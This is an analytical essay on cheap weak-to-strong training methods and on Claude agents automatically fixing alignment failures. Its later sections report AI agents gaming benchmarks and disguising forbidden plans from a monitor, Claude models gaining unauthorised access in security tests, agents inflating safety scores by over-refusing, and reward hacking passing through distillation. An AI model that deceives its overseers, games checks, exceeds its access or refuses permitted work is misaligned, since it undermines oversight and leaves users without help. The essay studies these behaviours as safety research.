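The fairer test of weak supervision is the dataset in which Qwen 1.5B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 0.5B wrote the rejected ones. Training on it raised the student's average score from 57.2 to 59.3, although Qwen 1.5B itself averaged only 45.8. Over a third of that gain was on MATH, where even Qwen 1.5B had outscored the student before the training.

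A more serious objection is that the student had already learned from strong supervisors. Geng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Tülu-3-8B-SFT had trained on answers written by people or by GPT-4o. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the model's fine-tuning data included material built to teach mathematics, coding and instruction following, as well as chat data from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Alibaba had also post-trained the two weak supervisors, both Qwen models, to answer questions. The experiment therefore replaced strong supervision in one stage of post-training, after an earlier stage that had used it.

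This weakness matters less to a follower, who can start by downloading the fine-tuned model, as the researchers did. But the strong supervision behind that model dates from when its makers trained it. To teach a new model what current frontier models can do, the follower would still need good examples for SFT or a way to check the model's own attempts.

The researchers tested no student above 8 billion parameters and list larger models among the open questions. They compared their results with Tülu 3, which is an open recipe, so a company that equals it has caught up with a model it could have downloaded for free. None of the eleven tests resembles a long programming task, and scores on the two that involve code hardly improved.

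### Later experiments

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answer the first of these objections in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* by using only supervisors that scored below the student, Qwen3-8B. The student's average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 72.5 to 74.7 when Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3 1.7B wrote the rejected ones. It rose to 77.2 with a pair of small DeepSeek-R1 models, but DeepSeek had trained those models on the outputs of its much larger R1, so the student was still learning indirectly from a strong model.

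They then trained a separate set of small parameter adjustments for each of three pairs and merged them, which raised the average to 79.3. The method also worked on questions that require several rounds of searching, which is closer to the work of an AI agent. On those questions, four pairs together raised the score from 50.7 to 58.0. Training on all the pairs in one run worked less well than using the best pair alone. A pair from another family of search models, ZeroSearch, lowered the student's score by 1.3 points on the one test reported.

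*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning in Nvidia's Nemotron-8B. Training the model to prefer a 7B model's worked solutions to a 3B model's helped about as much as training it to prefer DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions to its incorrect ones. Training it to imitate the 7B model's solutions made its reasoning worse, as in the earlier experiments.

One of their results doesn't fit easily with a simple account of the delta. They paired solutions from a single 4B model in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers. Every combination raised the student's maths score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and that the final answer matters less. That is plausible, but gains of one or two points might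 also come partly from DPO training itself. The control experiments with reversed pairs count against that explanation for Llama, but not necessarily for a reasoning model.

The most direct challenge came in October 2026 from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026). It used the Allen Institute's preference data for a small Olmo 2 model, in which many models had written the answers and an AI judge had ranked them. The researchers had fixed pairs of models rewrite all the answers and always labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Training on the judged data raised OLMo-2-1B-SFT's score by an average of 4.8 points across four tests. Across five fixed pairs, the average change was −0.1. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all improved when trained on the judged data, but three of them got worse when trained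 on data from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B.

Their explanation is the one that the bold headings suggest. If two models always fill the same roles, any habit that separates them predicts which answer is chosen. Suppose that the larger model uses bullet points in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q. Someone who looks only at the bullet points can then pick the chosen answer with accuracy

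½ + ½ · |p − q|

Suppose, with invented figures, that a habit appears in 80 percent of one model's answers and 30 percent of the other's. The chosen answer could then be guessed correctly in 75 percent of pairs from the habit alone. More data from the same two models would not help, because it would contain the same habit. In practice the habits were strong. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer answer in 82 percent of pairs. Two Olmo models wrote answers of about equal length, but a simple classifier could still often tell chosen from rejected by formatting alone. During training the students became very good at telling chosen answers from rejected ones, but their test scores hardly rose.

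When the answers came from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average improved for three of the four students tested, though the judged data remained better. The Allen Institute had similar problems when it used delta pairs alongside judged ones in Olmo 3. One of the problems Geng and Lambert list is a model that introduced itself as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

These findings need not contradict the original result. Curci and colleagues did not test any of the three pairs that Geng's team used, and most of their students were finished chat models with less left to learn from preference tuning. In Geng's best dataset, the chosen answers were also slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so training did not reward padding. Still, the recipe seems to depend heavily on the pair. A follower who picks a pair by size alone may gain six points or nothing, and can only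 find out by running tests with known answers. The results are good evidence for the argument's first premise, that weak supervision yields nearly what strong supervision yields, but only for one late stage of training small models with a well-chosen pair. They provide little evidence about larger models.

### What happened to safety

Geng and colleagues also ran six safety tests. Three measure whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. The other three use jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past the refusals. A higher score means a safer model.

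| Preference data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Eleven skill tests | Refusals | Jailbreak resistance | All six safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

Refusals of plain requests hardly changed. Nearly all the safety loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, and it was worst in the most capable student. That student's score on Do-Anything-Now, a set of role-play jailbreaks, fell from 87.7 to 62.3.

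The student's jailbreak resistance fell by 11 points when it was tuned on the original data, with GPT-4o as judge, and by 15.4 points when it was tuned on data from the best weak pair. The other two weak pairs lowered it less than the original data did, so weak supervision was not the main cause of the drop. The researchers conjecture that the cause is the prompts, which all the datasets share. If few prompts produce answers that differ in safety, the student can learn little about safety from the answer pairs.

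The paper offers a second conjecture for the extra loss with Qwen 3B, based on the idea of the delta. Qwen 3B is otherwise the "better" model, but it is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B, with a resistance score of 57.6 against 71.1. A student that moves towards the 3B model and away from the 1.5B would therefore move towards lower resistance.

The Llama pair doesn't fit this conjecture. Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 versus 74.4), yet the student trained on that pair still lost 8 points. The Qwen pair doesn't fit it either on WildJailbreak, one of the three jailbreak tests. The 3B model scored slightly higher there than the 1.5B, yet the student's score fell from 86.6 to 78.8. So the conjecture can explain at most part of the damage.

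Another possibility is that training a model to follow prompts better also makes it more willing to follow disguised harmful requests. Across the four datasets in the table, the more skill a student gained, the more jailbreak resistance it lost. Four datasets are too few to establish this link, but if the link is real, choosing a safer pair of supervisors would not solve the problem. The weak pair that preserved nearly all of the safety added only 2.1 points of skill.

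Any safety the students kept came from the previous stage, when the Allen Institute included refusals among the fine-tuning examples. *Tulu 3* found that this safety data had little effect on the model's other skills. A follower who starts from such a model inherits most of its refusals without extra work. A follower who starts from a base model and leaves out the safety examples would save some work and, by that finding, lose almost no performance.

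## Moving a small model's reinforcement learning gains into a larger model

Delta learning trains a student on the difference between two small models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) uses the difference between two versions of one small model, saved before and after reinforcement learning. The method, Direct-OPD, is meant to give a larger model the benefit of reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. Developers build much of a model's skill at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, so a cheap substitute would help a follower more than cheap preference tuning does.

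### Why reinforcement learning costs more on a large model

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training text, usually as several attempts at each problem, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses text that already exists. After each update, the model has to generate new attempts because the old ones no longer reflect its current behaviour. A larger model needs more computation for every token it generates.

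The reward also carries little information. A solution can run to thousands of tokens, but it gets a single score, which doesn't show which steps helped. If all attempts at a problem get the same score, the model learns nothing from them under the usual method.

Feng and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 1,500 rounds. Each round used 512 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of about 6 million attempts of up to 16,384 tokens. The run took about 160 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips. Reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model took about 320 hours.

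### The before-and-after difference as a reward

Direct-OPD works as follows:

1. The developer trains a small model with reinforcement learning and keeps a copy of the original.
2. The large student attempts a problem.
3. At each position in the attempt, a program lists the 16 tokens to which the student gives the highest probability. Both versions of the small model compute their own probabilities for these tokens.
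4. Each token's reward is log p_after − log p_before. The reward is positive if reinforcement learning made the small model more likely to write that token there, and negative if it made the model less likely to.
5. Training raises the student's probability for tokens with positive rewards and lowers it for the others. A penalty keeps the student close to its starting point.

Nobody has to check the student's answers, and every token gets its own reward, so the student needs far fewer attempts. The standard run has 300 rounds of 256 attempts, or about 77,000 in total, with each attempt capped at 2,048 tokens.

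Suppose the student has just reached an answer, and its next word is either "Check", which starts a test of the result, or "So", which ends the solution. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | "Check" | "So" |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward | +1.39 | −0.17 |
| Student before transfer | 0.40 | 0.60 |
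| Student after transfer | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The last row comes from the result that training would reach in theory:

p_new ∝ p_student · (p_after / p_before)^(1/α)

Here α is the strength of the penalty, which the example sets to 1. For "Check" this gives 0.40 × 4, or 1.60, and for "So" it gives 0.60 × 0.84, or 0.51. Scaling these two values to add up to 1 gives 0.76 for "Check" and 0.24 for "So".

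Copying the small model would have had the opposite effect, lowering the student's probability for "Check" from 0.40 to 0.20. Reinforcement learning made the small model check its work more often, but still less often than the student already did.

The mathematical justification is the identity that underlies direct preference optimization. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises a reward r, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible result then satisfies

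log p_after − log p_before = r/β − c

where c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The difference therefore ranks answers exactly as the reward did, and anyone who has both versions of the model can recover that ranking. Real training only approximates this ideal. Feng and colleagues also set the penalty to zero when they trained their own small models, so the identity gives a reason to expect the method to work but no guarantee.

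*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) introduced an earlier version of this idea, called *emulated fine-tuning*. It adds the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned predictions to a large base model's predictions as the large model writes. This gave the large model most of the gain in factual accuracy that tuning it directly would have brought. Proxy-tuning (2024) works in much the same way. Neither method changes the large model, so the small models have to run alongside it for every answer. Direct-OPD instead trains the change into the student, which can then run alone.

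### Results and price

In the main experiment, the small model was R1-Distill-1.5B, and its version after reinforcement learning was JustRL-1.5B. Feng and colleagues transferred the difference between these models to three students, then tested the students on two years of AIME, an American high school mathematics competition.

| Model | AIME 2024, before and after | AIME 2025, before and after |
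|---|---|---|
| Small model (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Direct-OPD) | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B (Direct-OPD) | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (Direct-OPD) | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Only the 7B and 4B students really test weak supervision, because both already scored higher than the small model did after its training. The 7B student started at 56.7 on AIME 2024. Training it to copy JustRL-1.5B outright lowered its score to about 50, while Direct-OPD raised it to 63.1. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the gain from Direct-OPD is about two more correct answers.

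A second small model was much stronger, scoring 61.8 before reinforcement learning and 72.5 after it, but it didn't help the students much more than the first one had. Qwen3-1.7B reached 59.0 and the 7B student reached 61.2. The small model's final score seems to matter less than how much reinforcement learning changed the model.

The transfer to Qwen3-1.7B took four hours on eight A100s. That costs $64 at two dollars per GPU-hour, the rate used for the Olmo 3 figure. Feng and colleagues compare the result with Polaris, which reached a similar score by running reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-1.7B. That took at least a week on 32 A100s, or about $10,800 at the same rate.

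The $64 doesn't include training the small model. At two dollars per chip-hour, the 160-hour run described above would cost about $10,200, and reinforcement learning on the 7B model would cost about $20,500 if it used the same 32 chips. A developer that has to do the small run itself therefore saves about half. A follower that can download both versions of a suitable small model pays only for the transfer. But a frontier developer can also use the method, and may save more because its models are larger.

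When the small model had trained for at least 600 rounds, the 7B student also scored higher on AIME 2025 after the transfer than after a comparable time in direct reinforcement learning. After only 300 rounds, the small model had smaller gains to transfer.

### Several weak teachers

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) presents another method, W2S-OPD. For each token, it adds the difference between two small models' predictions to the original student's prediction, and trains the student to match the sum. In theory this leads to the same formula as Direct-OPD, but Yu and colleagues tried more kinds of pairs and could use several pairs in one run.

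Their student was Qwen3-8B, which averaged 17.0 on four sets of competition problems. Training it on the difference between a 4B model before and after reinforcement learning raised that average to 51.8, while training it to copy the trained 4B model raised it to 46.5. In another run, the researchers used one 4B model trained on mathematics and another trained on programming, and matched each training problem to the model for its subject. The student then averaged 52.1 on mathematics, and its coding average rose from 57.6 to 61.1.

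The trained 4B model was small but not weak, since it averaged 48.8 on the mathematics problems, almost three times the student's initial score. When Yu and colleagues used only supervisors that were worse than the student, the gains were much smaller. Supervision based on the difference between an ordinary 4B model and a 0.6B model raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0 to 23.0. Supervision based on the difference between one 4B model's predictions with a correct hint and with a wrong hint raised it only to 18.4.

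Yu and colleagues got their low starting scores with Qwen3's mode for reasoning at length before answering switched off. Qwen3-4B scored 21.6 on AIME 2024 this way, whereas Feng and colleagues started from 72.5. Some of the large gain may therefore come from restoring an ability that Alibaba had already trained into the student and the experiment had disabled. Feng and colleagues gained 5 to 6 points with stronger students, which is probably a better guide to what a follower could add to a finished model.

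### Tests by other groups

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Waypoint-OPD*, tried Direct-OPD on larger students. They trained a Qwen3-4B model with reinforcement learning and transferred the difference to three others, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. Across seven mathematics tests, Direct-OPD beat copying for all three students:

| Student | Before | Copying the 4B model | Direct-OPD |
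|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 |

It also beat copying on programming problems, where the 30B student's average rose from 50.3 to 56.4. Hou and colleagues then improved the method by saving a third version of the small model halfway through training. They ignored the difference wherever the two halves of training had pushed the model's preferences in opposite directions, which added 1.2 to 2.7 points. As in the main W2S-OPD test, though, the trained 4B model was far ahead of the students at the start.

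Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, got a much worse result with Direct-OPD. Their Qwen3-8B student scored 35.0 on AIME 2024 with it, compared with 46.6 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 46.9 with copying. These scores are averages over five points during training, which lowers the score of a method that starts slowly. Hou and colleagues instead reported each student's best saved version. Park and colleagues also used a less thoroughly trained 4B model and kept the original paper's settings. Feng and colleagues had found that the best penalty strength varies between pairings, so a follower should expect to spend some time and money on tuning.

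Park and colleagues' own method reached 66.9. The large student does its own reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers, and the method uses the small model's before-and-after difference only to amplify the part of each update that lies along the same line. The student reached the small model's level in 33 to 67 percent fewer updates than with ordinary reinforcement learning. However, it has to write full attempts again, so the method loses much of the compute savings of Direct-OPD.

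### Which differences transfer

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, trained one student, Qwen3-8B, on the difference between the two models in each of ten pairs. The student's average on eight mathematics tests was 18.4 before this training. The difference that reinforcement learning had made to a 4B model added 26.8 points, and the difference from supervised fine-tuning of the same model added 18.2. Pairs that differed only in size or generation changed the score by between −1.0 and +8.2 points. A follower therefore can't rely on picking a large and a small model off the shelf, because one of the two needs to have had the right training.

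The trained model can be compared with a different untrained model instead of its own earlier version. When Wu and colleagues compared the trained 4B model with an untrained 1.7B model, the student still gained 25.9 points. This helps a follower when a developer has released a trained model but not its earlier version.

The gains also depend on the student model. Differences between Qwen3 models barely helped students from the older Qwen2.5 generation, whose scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.7 points. Replacing the untrained Qwen3 model in the comparison with a Qwen2.5 model raised the gains to between 2.3 and 6.7 points, but those students still scored below 10 percent. On programming, the 4B difference that had added 26.8 points in mathematics added only 2.3 points to Qwen3-8B's score.

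### Learning from a weak reasoner's written solutions

A simpler approach is to fine-tune the student on solutions that a small model has written. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, found that this recovered about 94 percent of the benefit of reinforcement learning in their best-known case. The teacher was a 1.5B model that had been through reinforcement learning and scored 59.0 on MATH. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 60.2. Reinforcement learning raised the student to 80.2, and training on the teacher's solutions raised it to 79.0. The share recovered is

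(79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94

Yuan and colleagues got this figure by keeping only solutions with correct final answers, which requires an answer key. When they used every solution, the student scored 71.2 and recovered 58 percent. With a 0.5B teacher and no filtering, the student fell to 52.0, below its starting score.

In the delta learning experiments, fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers made the student worse. It probably helped here because the teacher worked through problems in many explicit steps, which the student did not usually do. With a 32B teacher that had no reasoning training, the student reached 67.2, lower than with the 1.5B teacher. Training on solutions that ended in wrong answers still raised the student to 70.2.

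The approach also worked on a 32B student. Training with correct solutions from a 14B teacher raised its average over five tests from 38.9 to 59.8, above the teacher's 54.7. Training the 7B student took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning. As with Direct-OPD, someone first had to run reinforcement learning on the small teacher.

### What a follower would still need

These results support the first premise more strongly than the labelling experiments did, because the students solve problems instead of judging other people's solutions. But the largest students had about 30 billion parameters, and several of the students had already been distilled from larger models. DeepSeek trained the R1-Distill models on the outputs of its much larger R1, and Yu and colleagues note that Alibaba distilled a 235-billion-parameter model into the smaller Qwen3 models. It is unclear how much Direct-OPD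 would add to a large base model without such training.

The methods also still need checkable tasks. The student in Direct-OPD needs no answer key, but the small model needed one for its reinforcement learning. Competition mathematics suits this well because a program can check final answers against the key. A long software project is harder to score, and a small model may never complete one. Reinforcement learning would then have no successful attempts to reinforce, and there would be no improvement to transfer.

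Direct-OPD compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same token, so the models need a shared vocabulary. Hou and colleagues state this as a condition, and Yu and colleagues assume it in their derivation. Feng and colleagues moved gains between the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, but both descend from Alibaba's Qwen models. A follower whose base model splits text into tokens differently could use Yuan and colleagues' approach, which needs only written solutions.

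A further risk is reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task properly. Subtracting the earlier version removes faults the small model had all along, but a trick it learned during reinforcement learning would remain in the difference, and the student would be rewarded for it. The trick would be hard to spot from the reward alone, since Feng and colleagues found that a higher reward sometimes came with worse test scores.

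A transferred change can be harmful as well as useful. The closest evidence comes from ordinary distillation, where a student model learns to copy its teacher. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B teacher that gave better scores to overlong, repetitive answers, and a student that came to produce such answers. With JustRL as the teacher, the student's accuracy rose by 16.2 points without severe repetition. The outcome therefore depended on which answers the teacher scored highly, and Direct-OPD relies on a small model's scores in the same way.

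## A weaker Claude model aligns a stronger one

The methods described so far transfer skills, such as writing better chat replies or solving harder maths problems. The third premise is that a follower who uses them gets the capability without the safety. Jailbreak resistance fell in the delta learning experiments, but a follower could repair such damage if safety training were cheap too. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do that repair. The agents worked first on small open-weight models and then on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

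### How the agents worked

Each run dealt with one alignment failure, such as deception, in one target model. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before they started, four agents running a smaller Claude model surveyed the research literature for them. Each copy then repeated the same cycle:

1. It read the survey and the results so far, searched the web and chose a method.
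2. It wrote a short paper that described the method and the training data, along with a program to carry it out. It could not change the paper after seeing the results.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude, read the code and approved or rejected it.
4. The program trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model on several public benchmarks and posted the result where all five copies could see it.

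The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure completely secret.

The monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data or text written by Claude, another frontier model, or any model larger than the target. Without this rule, Claude could have written thousands of ideal answers and distilled its own alignment into the target. Instead, the agents mostly built their training data from templates, public datasets and the target model's own answers.

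The best method against deception records a model's answer to a plain question, then trains the model to give the same answer under pressure. For example, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly. It may answer Sydney if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing answer, or if the prompt contains a document that gives Sydney as the capital. This training alone might teach the model to contradict whatever a prompt asserts, so the method adds pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model learns to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The whole dataset has 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

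### The share of the safety gap closed

The study measures success on each benchmark by the share of the safety gap that a method closes:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A perfect score is 1. The target model for hallucination, for example, started at 0.577 on a test of whether its answers stick to a source document, which left a gap of 0.423. A method that raised the score by 0.212, to 0.789, would close half of that gap.

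Chen and colleagues then combine the scores on each failure's n benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. If a method closes 90, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks, its combined score is 33 percent, while the ordinary average would be 47. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest one.

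Unlike the PGR in the labelling experiments, this measure doesn't use a supervisor's score, and its upper end is perfection, which may be unreachable with any known training method. A method could therefore match the best in use and still close only part of the gap.

### Results on small open models

The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap:

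| Failure | What the model does | Target model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
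| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
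| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

All of these were finished chat models, which the researchers chose because they had plenty of room for improvement. The agents repaired particular faults in them rather than turning a base model into a safe assistant from scratch.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on the secret benchmark. The selected methods still worked when the researchers applied them to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. A follower could therefore search for a method on a small model and use it on a somewhat larger one.

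The researchers also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge model rates the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. On prompt injection, the best method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, which is 86 percent of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28 percent of the way, although the same method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks. The audit is harsher because a single lapse determines the score for a whole conversation. Still, the benchmarks alone would have made the deception problem look much closer to being solved than it was.

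The appendices to Chen and colleagues' report also show some loss of skill. A method failed the capability check only if a score fell by more than the margin of error, in practice roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following detailed instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. General knowledge mostly held up. The original report says the methods preserve general capability, while the retitled version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says they "largely" preserve it.

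### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also recruited 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the experts $150 an hour.

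Anthropic's summary of the study illustrates the result with deception, where Claude's runs closed 85 percent of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20 percent. Claude's figure averages the best methods from long searches, while the human figure averages single attempts. Claude's best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea, and both worked mainly by training the model to give its own honest answer under pressure.

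The people could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each failure and keep the one that scored best. The geometric mean makes this difference more important, because an idea that helped on two benchmarks but slightly hurt a third scored zero. An agent would see that score and fix the problem. The researchers see the result as evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply and leave people to refine the best ones, rather than as a direct comparison of agents and people.

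People still chose the benchmarks, and the results depended heavily on that choice. In one trial, the agents had only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve. Their winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 percent on a second. On a third, it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12 percent.

### Cheating by the agents

After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor (some attempts fit more than one category). Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and the researchers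 did not include any of the 39 in their reported results.

The count depends on agents writing down their intentions, as one did when it reasoned that resubmission was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic says it is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models. A follower who runs the same system with fewer checks could end up with a model that only looks safer.

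### Larger models and more refusals

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers also searched for methods that address ten failures at once. Twelve copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent a week on each of two larger open-weight models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Petri audits replaced the benchmarks, and the combined score penalised a method for any failure it did not improve. The best accepted versions closed 22 percent of the gap for GLM-4-32B and 39 percent for Qwen2.5-72B.

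The agents found versions that scored higher, mostly by making the models refuse more requests. One version of GLM-4-32B reached 48 percent and beat the accepted winner on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions of that model, 69 had this fault. Fixing one of the ten failures rarely made another worse, so the main drawback of more safety was a less helpful model. That drawback would matter more to a commercial follower than the price of the training.

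### Sonnet 5 and the unfinished Opus 4.8

In all these runs, a strong model improved weaker ones. The last experiment reversed the order, because Anthropic would eventually like its current models to align stronger successors. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training. The checkpoint had already had some supervised fine-tuning on alignment-related examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

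Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures together, and Petri again provided the score. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one of the failures, increased refusals of harmless requests or made the trained model more likely to recognise a test.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 datasets. The best one had about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the gap between the checkpoint and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after full production training, had closed 72 percent, so Sonnet 5's dataset achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from production training. This result on a commercial model is better than April's, when a method found by Claude agents gave Claude Sonnet 4 no measurable gain.

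The restriction to data makes the result more surprising. In a separate trial on sycophancy in a small Qwen model, agents that could only choose the data for ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6 percent of the gap, while agents that could also change the training method closed 26 percent. Data alone may have worked on Opus 4.8 because earlier training had already taught it how a well-behaved assistant acts, so it needed only a few examples to do so more consistently. A follower's base model might not respond as readily.

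Sonnet 5 is also a weak supervisor only by comparison with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes it as the company's most capable Sonnet model, though less capable than its Opus and Mythos models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the Opus 4.8 checkpoint 158, a far smaller gap than the one between the two Qwen models in the April experiment. The result shows that a model can help align a slightly better one, but it is little evidence that a small free model could do the same.

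### What "15,000 times more efficient" counts

According to Anthropic's summary, the winning dataset of just over 2,000 examples is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production alignment procedure. This figure appears to compare the number of training examples. If so, production training uses about 30 million.

The figure leaves out the other datasets that Sonnet 5 tried, the audits needed to score them and the checkpoint's earlier fine-tuning, so it doesn't mean that alignment became 15,000 times cheaper or faster. Production training also has a much wider purpose than lowering ten audit scores. Anthropic notes, for example, that the study did not measure political bias.

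The full report makes a more modest comparison with published training recipes. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, about 125 times as many examples, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million, nearly 600 times as many. Those recipes also trained the models to be useful assistants, so even these ratios overstate the reduction in data for safety training alone.

### How much the audit score proves

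Some of the 65 percent in the Opus 4.8 experiment may reflect a good fit to the Petri audit in particular. Sonnet 5 was trying to improve the Petri score, and the 65 percent is the best of more than 50 attempts. The researchers report no separate test of the winning version. In the runs on small models, Petri was an independent test, because the agents had been trying to improve other scores.

In an earlier study, Anthropic trained one of its own models on ethical dilemmas similar to those in a test of misaligned behaviour. The model then behaved better on the test, but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, generalised more widely. Templates aimed at ten known failures could easily resemble the first kind of training more than the second.

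In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The August results are compatible with this because they measured ten failures in fairly similar conversations, but that also makes them weaker evidence about a model that works alone for days on unfamiliar tasks.

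Lindsey's remark applies to expensive alignment training as well as cheap training, so it also casts doubt on the 72 percent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had switched off their cyber safeguards for the tests. It attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, and also to two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. If production training leaves such faults in place, a follower who matches the leader's audit scores has not matched a model that is known to be safe, and the leader's practice lead is smaller than those scores suggest.

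Better tests might settle the matter, but they don't exist yet. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls evaluations for misalignment "still nascent". Such evaluations have to establish whether a model will misbehave, which is harder than establishing what it can do.

The study also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning, which may reward habits that safety training had suppressed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Until there are reliable answers, a follower should probably do the safety training last, or at least repeat it after every later stage.

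### What outsiders can now do

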